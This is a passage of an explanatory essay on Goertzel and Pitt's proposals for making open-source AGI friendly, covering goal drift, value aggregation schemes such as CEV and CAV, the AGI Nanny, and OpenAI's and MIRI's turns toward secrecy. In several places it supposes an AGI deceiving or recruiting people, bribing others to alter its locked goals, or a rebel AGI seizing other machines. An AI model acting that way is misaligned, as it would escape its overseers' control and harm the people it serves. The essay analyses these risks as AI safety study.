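In a 2008 blog post, *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, Goertzel had already described "goal drift", in which an AGI repeatedly modifies its own code and, through unintended consequences, ends up with different goals from those it started with. He wrote that he had found some new ways of thinking about the problem but no answer.

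Goertzel's most ambitious design for preventing goal drift was GOLEM, the Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture. Goertzel (2014) described it as a structure that could be built around many different AGI systems and would use a powerful narrow AI to estimate probabilities. He argued informally that such a system might keep its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence, and hoped it would be "probably beneficial" and "almost surely not destructive".

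In the 2012 dialogue, Goertzel described GOLEM as the AI he would ideally create if computing power were no object, and said it was unclear whether anybody would ever be able to build it. He still thought it was greater progress towards a Friendly AI than anything the Singularity Institute had published. It is at least a direct attempt at the problem that worried Yudkowsky. But if it worked as intended, it would preserve its initial goal even if that goal were foolish, so people would still have to choose the goal correctly.

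In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) proposed giving an AGI a "metagoal", a goal about how to manage its other goals. One kind of metagoal would lead the AGI towards a state in which its goals stayed the same, and another would let them evolve at a moderate pace. He wrote that the problem of controlling how a self-modifying AGI's goals change would not be fully solvable in any general and realistic way.

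Part of this work rests on a theorem about repeated changes. Let *F* stand for one round of self-revision, and let *d*(*x*, *y*) measure how different two versions of the AGI are. *F* is a contraction if there is a number *c* below 1 such that, for any two versions *x* and *y*,

$$d(F(x), F(y)) \le c\, d(x, y)$$

If *c* is 1/2, for example, two versions that start 8 units apart are at most 4 units apart after one revision and at most 1 after three. By the theorem, repeated revision then leads to a single version *x*\* that further revision leaves unchanged, so *F*(*x*\*) = *x*\*. Goertzel only sketched the mathematics, but he applied the idea to probability distributions over an AGI's possible states, so the system could keep varying from moment to moment while its general pattern of behaviour settled down.

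A contraction leads to the same end from every starting point. In the simplest case, where the metagoal and the way of measuring change stay fixed, an AGI's final goals would therefore depend on how it revised itself, not on its initial goals. A mistaken initial goal might then disappear, but builders could also lose an excellent one if they got the method of revision wrong.

### Slow self-improvement, with people involved

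Goertzel and Pitt thought it more poetic than scientific to compare an AGI's self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, since nobody had experimented with such self-improvement and it might run into unknown bottlenecks. They still thought developers should reduce the risk, mainly by minimizing how much an AGI improved itself in isolation.

Goertzel and Pitt proposed giving the AGI a strong built-in desire to consult people and other AGIs about changes to itself. They expected these consultations to slow the AGI down, but thought the delay worthwhile because other people's involvement should make a sudden turn for the worse less likely. They noted that this was almost the opposite of "AI boxing", or confining an AGI to a tightly controlled environment with little outside contact.

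A box is supposed to limit the damage a bad AGI can do, while the aim of consultation is to keep a reasonably good one from going bad. If an AGI with many human contacts does go bad, however, it has many more opportunities to deceive or recruit people. A careful team could combine the two approaches by working closely with an AGI that had no internet access, but this would rule out the wide public contact that Goertzel and Pitt wanted.

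Goertzel and Pitt had reasons to prefer giving an AGI a desire to consult people about changes to itself over locking its code. Bugaj and Goertzel had doubted that programmers could prevent an intelligent AGI from modifying itself, since it could learn to program with the same tools they used. They also feared that rigid restrictions might produce something like a malicious teenager rebelling against its parents. In 2024 Goertzel added that an AGI might ask, bribe or negotiate with others to change its supposedly unchangeable parts. That is a sensible warning about locks, but the people an AGI consults can be bribed or persuaded too. The desire to consult is also one of the AGI's goals, so it only works as a safeguard if it persists when the AGI modifies itself.

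Developers may also reduce human involvement just to save time. If an AGI's suggestions have been good for months, the people it consults may start to approve them without much study. The consultation would then become a formality without anyone having decided to end it.

### What would stop a fork?

In an open project, anyone who found the consultations too slow could copy the code and remove them. Suppose an AGI can find one change a day that makes it 1% more capable, and people need a month to examine each change. After a year, the supervised AGI would have made 12 changes and become about 13% more capable, while an unsupervised copy would have made 365 and become nearly 38 times as capable as it was at the start. Improvements would probably become harder to find, which would narrow the gap, but people would still be tempted to skip the consultations.

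Goertzel and Pitt knew that an open-source licence could not stop others from using the code to build a different kind of AGI. They imagined one team using OpenCog to build an AGI Nanny, the guardian that Goertzel had proposed, while a rival team in more of a hurry used its own fork of the code to build an AGI that improved itself rapidly. They presented this as a possible outcome and did not say how the first team would win.

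The project could gain some time by publishing its code but keeping the taught AGI private. Anyone who forked the code would then start with what Goertzel called a childlike mind and have to educate it before it was much use. But they could leave out the lessons in sharing, which might shorten the education considerably. Outsiders would also be unable to test the taught AGI, and they could learn little from the code alone about the goals it had acquired.

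## What did Goertzel and Pitt ask of society and of the timetable?

The last five of Goertzel and Pitt's nine proposals are mostly about the society in which an AGI will operate. Someone who forks an open AGI can delete the safeguards in its code, but the AGI will still have to operate in that society. The proposals concern where an AGI's values come from, how people settle their differences over those values, whether AGIs can police one another, and how fast the work should go. They would matter much less if governments stopped the research, so Goertzel and Pitt first argued that governments were very unlikely to do so.

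### Would governments ban AGI?

Goertzel and Pitt's argument depends on what they called an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that makes it obvious to politicians and the public that useful human-level AGI is possible fairly soon.

Before such a moment, a government would have to ban AI that people already like. Goertzel and Pitt could not imagine the US government forcing search engines back to the standard of AltaVista in 1997, Wall Street firms giving up their trading programs, or anyone enforcing an IQ limit on video-game characters. They also did not think a law could separate AGI research from the rest of AI. A dozen AGI experts had recently met, largely to devise tests for distinguishing the two, and had reached no definite conclusion.

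Goertzel and Pitt argued that after a Sputnik moment, the benefits of AGI would be too obvious for a ban to hold. If some countries banned it, others would speed up, and the technology would advance faster than diplomats could negotiate. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that if progress stalled after the first breakthrough, there might be time for treaties like those on nuclear weapons. But a country can hide a computer program more easily than a nuclear test. A widely broken ban might even be worse than none, because it would leave the work to those least concerned with ethics.

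The LessWrong post that introduced the paper, *[link] Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, called this part pretty convincing. One commenter suggested restrictions on cryptography as a precedent for controlling software, and another replied that those restrictions had proved infeasible and governments had abandoned them. Goertzel told Muehlhauser the same year that in a democracy a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but stopping someone else's takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria.

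So far the main prediction has held. The nearest thing to a Sputnik moment was probably the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Companies and governments mostly responded by investing more, and by December 2026 no major power had banned AGI research.

Some of the supporting arguments have held up less well. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 avoids the problem of defining AGI by placing extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is crude, and lawmakers may have to change it, but they can enforce it without defining intelligence. The work has also become harder to hide. Goertzel and Pitt were thinking of software that a small team could write almost anywhere, while the leading systems of the 2020s need huge data centres of specialised chips. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced of these chips to China since 2022.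 Governments therefore have better means of enforcing a ban than Goertzel and Pitt expected, at least until somebody finds a way to build AGI on much less hardware.

### Values from the Global Brain

The fifth proposal is to link the AGI tightly with the "Global Brain", a term for all the world's people, computers and communications viewed as one information system. Some futurists, such as Francis Heylighen, thought this system was much more important than AGI. Goertzel and Pitt expected AGIs to become far more intelligent than any system in which people were a significant part, but suspected that an AGI would develop differently if it spent its early years in contact with a wide range of people.

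If many people taught the AGI through online games, it would have to decide whose feedback to trust. It might consider how often other players chose to interact with someone again. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that social acceptance is hard to measure. It is also a doubtful guide to ethics, since a charming swindler would score well and a group of friends could raise one another's scores.

People could also supply the AGI's top goals. Researchers might ask them questions, record their reactions to hypothetical cases, or analyse what they write on social media. Goertzel and Pitt cited a precedent from New Zealand, where the police invited the public in 2007 to help write a new Policing Act on a wiki before a draft went to parliament.

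### Bob Jones and the Martians

Whoever collects people's wishes still has to turn them into one set of goals, and many of the wishes will conflict. Goertzel and Pitt compared Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) with an alternative of Goertzel's by imagining a man called Bob Jones, who often strongly wants to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent.

CEV starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful AI would consider what Fred would choose if he knew this. CEV extends the idea to moral growth. If Bob wants to kill Martians but wishes he were a person who did not, that desire would not be part of his contribution.

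The AI would then look for agreement among everyone's extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky thought a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might prevail over a weak, muddled preference of 60%, so he did not intend a simple majority vote. He also wanted the AI to require much less agreement to prevent something than to cause it. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

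In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel (2010) objected to a machine overruling him based on its idea of his better self. Yudkowsky had described a man, Fred, who wants to murder Steve but would be horrified by this if he became the person he hoped to be. In Goertzel's version, Fred wants to marry Susie, and the AI discovers that she reminds him of his mother and that a wiser Fred would be disgusted. Most people would want the AI to stop the murder, but far fewer would want it to cancel the wedding. Goertzel thought that finding out such things for oneself was part of being human. Yudkowsky agreed that a person should not push this kind of reasoning on a friend who still disagrees after hearing it, but thought different precautions applied to an AI.

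Goertzel's alternative, Coherent Aggregated Volition (CAV), takes people more as they are. It treats each person as having a set of goals and beliefs, and searches for a single set that does well on four measures:

- It is logically consistent.
- It is compact, meaning that a short description captures it.
- It is similar, on average, to the sets that people actually have.
- Evidence supports its beliefs.

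CAV would drop the desire to kill Martians because it is presumably uncommon and fits badly with the rest of human values. Bob's aspiration to nonviolence would get no special weight. If most people hated Martians, CAV might well keep the hatred, and Goertzel acknowledged that CAV would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than CEV would.

CAV also leaves many choices to whoever runs it. Suppose ten people rate how strictly an AI should limit a risky technology, from 0 to 10. Nine say 0 and one says 10. Minimising the average distance from their answers gives 0, minimising the average squared distance gives 1, and minimising the largest distance gives 5. All three methods are reasonable, but they lead to very different policies. Goertzel considered this freedom a feature, and suspected that CEV would leave as many choices open if anyone described it as precisely.

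Goertzel also had a small piece of evidence that extrapolation might go wrong. In experiments with PLN, OpenCog's reasoning method, he had repaired inconsistent sets of beliefs by changing one belief at a time. The result was sometimes very different from the original set, even when there was a consistent set close to the original. An AI that resolved Bob's contradictions step by step might similarly end up with someone Bob would not recognise, though Goertzel noted that this was not exactly what CEV would do.

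By 2012 Goertzel and Pitt thought people were misreading CAV as a plain average, and they preferred the name Coherent Blended Volition (CBV). A blend combines the most essential parts of each view into a new whole, and everyone has to agree that it keeps enough of their own view. For example, if Bob hated Martians because he feared an invasion, he and his opponents might settle on a defence that left peaceful Martians alone.

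| | Who works out the values? | Why would killing Martians drop out? |
|---|---|---|
| CEV | A highly intelligent program | Bob wishes to be a person who would not want it |
| CAV | A search program using people's actual goals and beliefs | Few people want it, and it fits badly with other values |
| CBV | People, with the help of online tools | Bob and the others agree on something that keeps the essence of their views |

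Goertzel and Pitt thought that people should define their collective values themselves, and that tools to help them would be much easier to build than a program for CEV. They also saw no strong reason to expect humanity's extrapolated wishes to converge. That doubt is fair, but people who talk to each other may not converge either. The Martians have no say in any of the three methods and are safe only as far as human beings care about them.

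All three also need someone powerful to use them. Hibbard (2005) complained in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* that Yudkowsky's scheme ignored the politics that would come before a superintelligence. A commenter on Goertzel's blog extended the complaint to CAV, arguing that neither scheme would have much effect unless the people who built and deployed AGIs decided that using it was in their interest.

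### Getting opponents to talk

CBV depends on serious discussion between people who disagree. Goertzel and Pitt thought the internet was poorly suited to this because it lets people find others who share their interests, encourages very short messages, and shows people search results that suit their existing views. Their sixth proposal is therefore to build tools for long, civil exchanges between opponents.

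Their model was a method, described in Adam Kahane's *Solving Tough Problems*, that had helped South Africa end apartheid peacefully. People with opposing views work out possible futures together in great detail. They get to know each other, argue about concrete situations instead of slogans, and sometimes think of an arrangement that neither side would have found alone. Goertzel and Pitt suggested that an AGI might eventually run this process for far more people by moderating their discussions, summarising their views and choosing participants who disagreed.

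South Africans had to keep living in the same country, which gave them a strong reason to agree. It is harder to see how billions of strangers would agree, or who would decide that enough of them had agreed. An AGI that summarised a debate about its own goals could also influence the outcome without anyone noticing.

Cox (2015), in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI*, went further and wanted the AGI itself to treat ethics as negotiation. He argued that philosophers usually present ethics as something one person can work out alone, given the right principle and the facts. In one classroom dilemma, a doctor can save four patients who need organs by killing a healthy fifth. A Harvard student suggested taking organs from one of the four, who would have died anyway, to save the other three. His professor said this was interesting but spoiled the example.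 Cox thought students should learn to do what this student did, because good negotiators look for options that remove a dilemma.

Cox also replaced the Golden Rule with a "Rainbow Rule" of treating others as they would have us treat them, which normally requires asking them. He wanted an AGI to understand objectivity as taking every side into account. Such an AGI might be more likely to look for solutions that people could accept, and the rule would at least give the Martians a say. But negotiation works best when each side has something the other wants. Cox acknowledged that an AGI could behave like the Athenians, who demanded that the weak island of Melos surrender and justified the demand only by their strength. A superintelligence that needed nothing from people would have to value their agreement in itself, so somebody would still have to give it that goal.

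He also drafted a law modelled on environmental impact statements. AI research would have to include public consideration of these questions, but the law would not prescribe the answers. Unlike a ban, it would not require lawmakers to decide which systems were too intelligent to allow.

### A trial with a thousand people

AI companies have since tried to collect values from the public. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the views of about 1,000 people with the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The participants lived in 19 countries, and about a third of the participants were in the United States. Each read 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each request, and explained the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

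The participants agreed with the AI's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, partly by hand and partly with an AI that suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

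The 80% is encouraging, but the AI that did the ranking had already learned from data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may have come from its training rather than the document. Participants also all had to read English. They judged each request separately, without weighing one principle against another, and OpenAI did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

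Of the three methods, OpenAI's process is closest to CAV, because OpenAI collected people's existing preferences and looked for the ones they shared. It did not ask what people would want if they were wiser, and the participants did not discuss their differences with each other, as CBV requires. Goertzel and Pitt also wanted the public's values to shape the AGI's top goals, whereas OpenAI said it was less likely to accept changes to its higher-level rules.

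An earlier trial gave the public more say in the rules. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang and colleagues (2024) gathered principles from about 1,000 American adults through Polis, an online deliberation platform, and trained a model on the resulting document. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the model showed less social bias than one trained on a standard set of principles. The survey also concluded that companies had explored such methods but did not seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

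The choice of participants can matter as much as the method. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compared models trained on the preferences of different groups. The model trained on a panel strictly balanced to resemble American adults followed Huang and colleagues' public principles best, ahead of one trained on everyone available. This is partly expected, since the principles also came from a sample of American adults.

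The companies still decide what to do with the answers. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes the document it uses to train its Claude models as its own vision of their values. A government that wanted to dictate the contents of such documents would face First Amendment obstacles in the United States, as Frazier (2026) argues in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*. Public projects may have more freedom. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that publicly run AI projects repeatedly draft, test and revise their principles with the public.

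### AGIs that police one another

The seventh proposal is to create a community of AGIs. If they have similar ethics and roughly equal power, the others can correct one that starts to go wrong.

Goertzel and Pitt conceded that a community of similar AGIs gives no protection if one member goes through a hard takeoff and changes its ethics at the same time, because the others would be too weak to stop it. They hoped that a single rebel might have trouble seizing the others' computers before they could respond. That depends on how quickly the rebel improves and how soon the others notice.

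The AGIs would need to understand one another's thoughts to notice in time. This would be easiest with a system like Douglas Lenat's Cyc, which stores its knowledge as explicit logical statements, but most AGI researchers doubted that such a system could reach general intelligence with the computers available. OpenCog mixed explicit statements with patterns that are harder to read, though not as hard as today's neural networks. Its designers planned a translator between individual minds, called Psynese, but had not yet built it.

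Goertzel and Pitt also pointed to BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and Bitcoin, a digital currency, both of which keep working as long as most of the network follows the rules. It is hard for one person to take over a very large network, but less hard for a government or company with a great many computers.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion wanted to protect an AGI's goals with a similar network. A community would award people reputation for good conduct and record it in a shared ledger like Bitcoin's. Changing an important goal would take more reputation than changing a minor one, and nobody could change the highest goal, "Be friendly". This might prevent tampering with the wording of the goals, but an AGI could still misunderstand what being friendly means, and its neighbours might share the misunderstanding. More varied AGIs would be less likely to share a mistake, but they might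 also have more trouble agreeing on what counts as a mistake.

### The AGI Nanny

The eighth proposal is that AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics should advance together, slowly enough for researchers to revise their ideas at each stage. Goertzel and Pitt did not expect a world government to enforce this, and thought such a government would have its own dangers. One alternative was the AGI Nanny, which would impose this pace by force.

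Goertzel (2011) described the AI Nanny in more detail in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*. The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a vast number of robots. It would help abolish disease and scarcity, and avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence, and would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

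Goertzel disliked the idea but compared it to government, which he also found odious and necessary. He argued that nobody can halt technology, that it lets people do more and more damage with less and less skill, and that humans will become unable to monitor it. He thought a Nanny would be much easier to build than a reliably friendly superintelligence, and that a permanent halt to new technology would be undesirable.

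Goertzel answered many objections, though some of his answers were not very reassuring. The Nanny was supposed to listen to thoughtful people who pointed out that it had misinterpreted its goals, but he admitted that it might misinterpret that instruction too. He thought the risk of being tortured for the password would discourage its builders from secretly programming it to obey only them, and that an open, international and democratic project would also make this less likely. He replied "Oops" to the objection that someone might discover a fatal flaw just after the Nanny took control.

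According to LessWrong's reference page *Nanny AI*, Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon thought a safe Nanny would require first solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel complained that they had not explained why. He thought a Nanny could be well above the human level without being designed to modify itself radically. Muehlhauser replied that an advanced AI would want to improve itself because this would help it achieve its goals. Goertzel thought this argument held only for AIs that compete with one another for resources.

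Even if Goertzel was right about that, a Nanny that never rewrote itself would still need very good goals, because it would have power over everyone from the start.

The Nanny also fits awkwardly with the case against bans. Goertzel said that installing it would take either unusual cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party acting alone. He expected cooperation to become much easier once leaders saw how serious the risks were. But then they might also agree to pause AGI research without putting a machine in charge. The Nanny's advantage would be that it could enforce the agreement after governments lost interest, but that same power makes it frightening.

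### Why start sooner?

Goertzel and Pitt's ninth proposal is to develop advanced AGI sooner, because computers and programming tools keep improving. Turning the same ideas into a working AGI would take longer in 2012 than in 2022, so an early start would give the theory of ethics more time to keep up. Yudkowsky had described a similar danger in 2004, writing that faster computers kept lowering how brilliant someone had to be to wipe out humanity by accident, but did not help at all with making an AI friendly.

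To see what an early start might achieve, suppose that an AGI takes 30 units of work, that a team can do one unit a year with today's tools, and that better tools double the team's speed every five years.

| | Length of the project | Years from now until AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 12 years | 12 |
| Start in 10 years | 5 years | 15 |
| Start now, and early results attract money that makes speed double every 2.5 years | 8 years | 8 |

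If tools improve at the same rate either way, starting now gives researchers 12 years with partly working systems instead of 5, but AGI arrives 3 years earlier. Starting now is better if researchers learn about ethics mainly by experimenting with such systems, as Goertzel believed, but worse if the problem is mostly mathematical, as Yudkowsky believed, because mathematicians can also work on it before the project starts.

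The proposal depends on early AGI work not making the tools improve faster. If it does speed them up, as in the last row, researchers still get more time with working systems than after a late start, but the world has 8 years to prepare instead of 15. Goertzel and Pitt expected that more exciting results would bring more resources to AGI. They thought some of these resources would go to ethics, but did not consider how the rest might shorten the timetable.

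Something like this happened to AI in general. After neural networks began to give impressive results in the 2010s, companies spent enormous sums on chips and data centres for them, and the resulting systems now help to write software. OpenCog played little part in this, but its developers had hoped to produce the kind of result that attracts money.

The LessWrong post expressed doubt that Goertzel and Pitt's approach would work after a hard takeoff or with a serious "hardware overhang", in which computers are already far more powerful than the first AGI needs. Starting early is partly meant to prevent such an overhang, but it won't if it also speeds up the hardware. A commenter called the ninth proposal "a little shaky" and noted that Goertzel would benefit if people followed it. That is true, but the missing answer about money and tools is a better reason to doubt the proposal.

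### Which proposals need open source?

Goertzel and Pitt wrote that some of their suggestions relied on open development. It is hard to find one that strictly does.

| Proposal | Does it need published code? | Does it depend on other builders? | Could a fork drop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ethical knowledge in several kinds of memory | No | No | Yes |
| 2. Teaching by stages | No | No | Yes, by skipping lessons |
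| 3. Stable top goals | No | No | Yes, by choosing other goals |
| 4. Slow self-improvement with people involved | No | Yes, since a faster rival could overtake | Yes |
| 5. Links with the Global Brain | No | No | Yes |
| 6. Discussion between opponents | No | Yes, they must use the results | It could ignore the results |
| 7. A community of AGIs | No, but a shared design helps | Yes, the most powerful AGIs must belong | Yes, by leaving |
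| 8. Software and ethics advancing together | No, but the theory should be public | Yes | Yes, unless a Nanny prevents it |
| 9. An early start | No | Yes, since the whole field sets the pace | No, but it could speed up later work |

A closed company can teach its AI carefully, survey the public about its values and run several AIs that check each other. OpenAI asked a thousand people how its models should behave, and it didn't have to publish the models' weights to do so. Openness helps most with the community of AGIs, because AGIs built from a common design should find it easier to read one another's minds.

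The first three proposals and the fifth can improve one AGI whatever other builders do, although the benefit to humanity may be small if a careless rival takes control. The fourth, seventh and eighth give much less protection unless all the leading builders take part, including any who have copied the code. A careful team could also fork a careless project and restore the safeguards, but it would then have to catch up with the original while working more slowly.

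## How did the two sides change their positions after 2012?

When Goertzel and Pitt published their nine proposals in 2012, most of the people arguing about open and closed AGI belonged to small, poorly funded groups. By the end of 2015, companies such as Google, Baidu, Facebook and IBM were driving progress in AI, as Goertzel (2015) pointed out in his review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Goertzel hoped that OpenCog could help shift the field from these companies towards volunteers, universities and start-ups.

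### Goertzel and the "vanguard"

Bostrom's book had brought the Singularity Institute's worries to a much larger audience, including Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Goertzel thought nearly all of its main ideas had first appeared in Yudkowsky's writing. He particularly disliked one he called "Friendly AI vanguardism", the belief that building a friendly AGI is so hard that humanity can trust only a small, select group to do it.

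As an example, he quoted Bostrom's suggestion that an international project might have to isolate its scientists and let them communicate with the outside world through a single vetted channel. Bostrom had added that such a project could give all of humanity a say in its aims even if it employed only one scientist. Goertzel's colleague Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer, called the idea "the highway to tyranny" because he thought whoever had guns and money would control the chosen few.

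Goertzel agreed with more of the Institute's case than his tone suggested. He accepted that an AGI free to modify itself would probably abandon its original goals eventually, but not that it would then quite likely wipe people out. He admitted that someone could privately fork open-source code to build killer robots or an evil superintelligence. He weighed this risk against two benefits of open source. People all over the world could contribute their insight, and he guessed that it would lead to several AGIs that had to coordinate with each other, which he thought would probably be safer than one.

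That winter Goertzel and Hibbard launched a petition for transparent AI with iCog Labs, an Ethiopian AI company. In the accompanying article, Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues were more specific than Hibbard's 2008 paper, asking for transparency about what people use AI for as well as how it works. They feared that a machine able to talk like a person might slip advertising or political persuasion into ordinary conversation, which people could resist only if they knew about it. Public knowledge of military AI might also create pressure for treaties like those against biological weapons.

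They also argued that open AI would reach poor countries sooner. A company takes a product to a poor country once it finds a way to profit there, while local developers can adapt an open program as soon as they can run it. But they did not explain in the article how to make a company or an army disclose anything, and they acknowledged that closed projects had far more money, computers and staff.

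### Would openness produce a better AGI?

Many readers of the article were alarmed by the idea of giving AGI code to everybody. Goertzel (2016) replied in *Transparent AGI* that they were imagining a finished AGI and asking who should have it. He agreed that a given AGI might be safer in the hands of a good group, but argued that the choice between open and closed development also affects what kind of AGI people build. He expected an open project to produce a more robust and beneficial one, because a more varied group of people would work on it and commercial goals would not blind them to certain risks.

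Suppose, for illustration, that a closed AGI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster through its own faults and a 2% chance of causing one through malicious use. If these chances are independent, the total risk is about 22%. If openness raises the risk from malicious use to 15%, it must reduce the risk from faults from 20% to less than 8% to make the AGI safer overall. Goertzel strongly suspected that openness would bring a large improvement, but he had no measurements, and OpenCog had not attracted the many contributors he was counting on.

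He credited Hibbard with observing that the answer depends on how AGI works. If a fairly simple trick makes one design far better than the others, there is a reasonable case for keeping it secret, provided one trusts the group that knows it. If the first AGI combines many components and takes years to build, a large community can contribute more, and secrets will probably leak as employees change jobs. The leading systems of the 2020s don't quite fit either description, because their basic design is widely known but a community of volunteers cannot easily supply the computers needed to train them.

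Goertzel concluded that he had no "knockout argument" for openness, and that his opponents had none for secrecy.

Other readers expected big companies to buy any small project that made progress. Goertzel answered that the companies could not buy everyone, because some developers, like OpenCog's, were idealists and others, like OpenAI's founders, were already rich. OpenAI turned out to be a poor example, since Goertzel himself noted on his website that it had not committed to long-term open development.

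### OpenAI repeats the argument

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research company. OpenAI (2015) said in its founding announcement of 11 December 2015 that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. It did not explicitly promise to publish an AGI, but Musk, one of its two chairmen, argued that the best defence against misuse was for as many people as possible to have AI, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*. Like Hibbard, he wanted to prevent a small group from having overwhelming power.

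Within weeks, someone sent Musk a link to Scott Alexander's essay against open AI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, joined the exchange on 2 January 2016 (TheWrap, *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI*). He wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the company approached its goal. In his view, its name promised everybody a share in the benefits of the finished AI, and the company could keep the research behind it private. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) later published these lines itself.

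Sutskever argued for closing on safety grounds because someone unscrupulous might set off a hard takeoff. In the passage Willison quotes, he imagined this person with an overwhelming amount of hardware, so he was thinking of a powerful rival rather than an amateur. He also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the short term and possibly the medium term. TheWrap concluded that OpenAI's openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic. That may be true of Sutskever's reasons, but Musk had publicly defended openness as a protection against concentrated power.

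By OpenAI's account, its leaders realised in early 2017 that building an AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. Its nonprofit has received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk and the other leaders agreed to create a for-profit company but disagreed about who should control it, and Musk left in February 2018. OpenAI announced the new company, which capped its investors' profits, in March 2019, according to its later timeline.

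OpenAI's releases became less open over the same period. In February 2019 it withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2, citing possible misuse, and published it that November. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an online service. In 2023 it would not reveal even the size of GPT-4, giving competition and safety as reasons.

The strongest evidence that OpenAI had a genuine safety motive is that Sutskever wrote his email before the company's leaders had worked out how much money they would need. But Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) reports that OpenAI released the email to defend itself against a lawsuit in which Musk accused it of becoming "a closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. The email gives only Sutskever's argument and does not show why the company made each later decision.

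OpenAI says it created the for-profit company to raise money. Its reasons for withholding its best models are harder to separate. Keeping GPT-4's design secret made it harder for careless builders to copy the model and for competitors to catch up, so the decision would have looked the same whether safety or competition mattered more.

OpenAI still releases some models openly. In 2026 people can download its speech-recognition model, Whisper, and the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two language models it published in August 2025 under a permissive licence that lets people use and modify them. It keeps the weights of its most capable models private. This pattern does not reveal OpenAI's motives either, since weaker models are both less dangerous and less valuable to competitors. It does support Bostrom's warning that a project free to close later cannot credibly promise to share its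 final result.

### What Yudkowsky wanted from a closed project

Yudkowsky thought OpenAI had done enormous harm by being open in the first place. In November 2017 he wrote that Musk had started "an openness fad and an arms race" and had probably got everyone killed. He believed Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had been trying to build a lead large enough to allow for safety work until Musk ruined the plan.

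These remarks come from a document that MIRI, as the Singularity Institute was now called, did not publish until May 2022. In it, Yudkowsky (2022), under the title *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, listed what a trustworthy AGI project would need:

| Requirement | What Yudkowsky considered adequate |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge understands the danger, and the board accepts that technical leaders may be ready to erase the AI if the board tries to open-source it |
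| Closure | All members agree to secrecy, and they share information only with colleagues who need it |
| Security | Not even a major government can easily steal the code unnoticed |
| Commitment to the common good | The leaders aim for something like CEV in the long run, and put not harming humanity first in the short run |
| Understanding of alignment | A technical leader can devise new safety measures and has the authority to impose them |
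| Resources | The project is two years ahead of everyone else |

Yudkowsky expected that a team would have an AGI for at least a year before it could safely use it for the one task that mattered, preventing anyone else from destroying the world. During that time, anyone who obtained the code could remove the safeguards, run the AGI at full power and cause a catastrophe. Even leaked ideas might let a rival build a dangerous AGI with a tenth of the labour. He therefore thought an open project would fail from the start.

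The list also shows how far Yudkowsky's view of power had moved. In 2003 he had told Hibbard that there was "nothing to fight over". Now he put trustworthy command first on the list, because whoever ran the first AGI could veto every later use of such machines, including any attempt to carry out CEV. A bad veto could permanently ruin the future even if the AGI worked perfectly. Hibbard had worried about much the same thing, but he wanted outsiders to watch the people in charge, while Yudkowsky wanted to put better people in charge.

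Yudkowsky did not think any existing project met his standard. He also warned that founding a new one would probably make things worse, since its leaders would not know which safety experts to believe. He thought a new project could succeed at that time only if its leaders trusted him or Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director. This may have been his honest opinion of the available experts, but it is also a good example of what Goertzel meant by vanguardism.

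### MIRI stops publishing

In November 2018, Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it specifically decided to release them. Since 2001 the Institute had kept its code secret but published its ideas, and it would now withhold most of its new ideas as well.

MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about intelligence and goals, and to find a way of building AI that people could understand from the beginning. Soares could not tell in advance whether the results would help only with safety, and he used two examples from mathematics to explain why. Interval arithmetic calculates a lower and an upper limit for each answer, so users know how large the error could be, but it does not make computers faster. MIRI could safely publish a discovery like that. But probability theory was central to the discovery of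 machine learning, and if MIRI's work was more like that, publishing it might help careless AI developers many years later.

MIRI also hoped that secrecy would speed up its work. Its researchers had been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to share, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep discussions private. Secrecy would also let them spend less time explaining half-formed thoughts to outsiders.

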